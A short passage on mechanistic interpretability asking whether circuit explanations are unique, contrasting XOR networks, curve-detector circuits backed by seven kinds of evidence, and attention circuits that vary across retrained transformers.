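Fixed weights don't guarantee a single explanation, since the XOR networks had fixed weights and no attention, yet more than one explanation fit them. The account of the curve detectors is less open to rival explanations because it had to fit seven kinds of evidence, not just a few correct outputs. Studies of attention circuits could set similarly strict tests, such as requiring a circuit to reproduce the model's full output on varied text.

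Researchers have searched for rival attention circuits and retrained transformers dozens of times, and they found variation among attention heads. The original evidence for curve circuits includes neither test, so this variation is not yet evidence that convolutional circuits are more stable.
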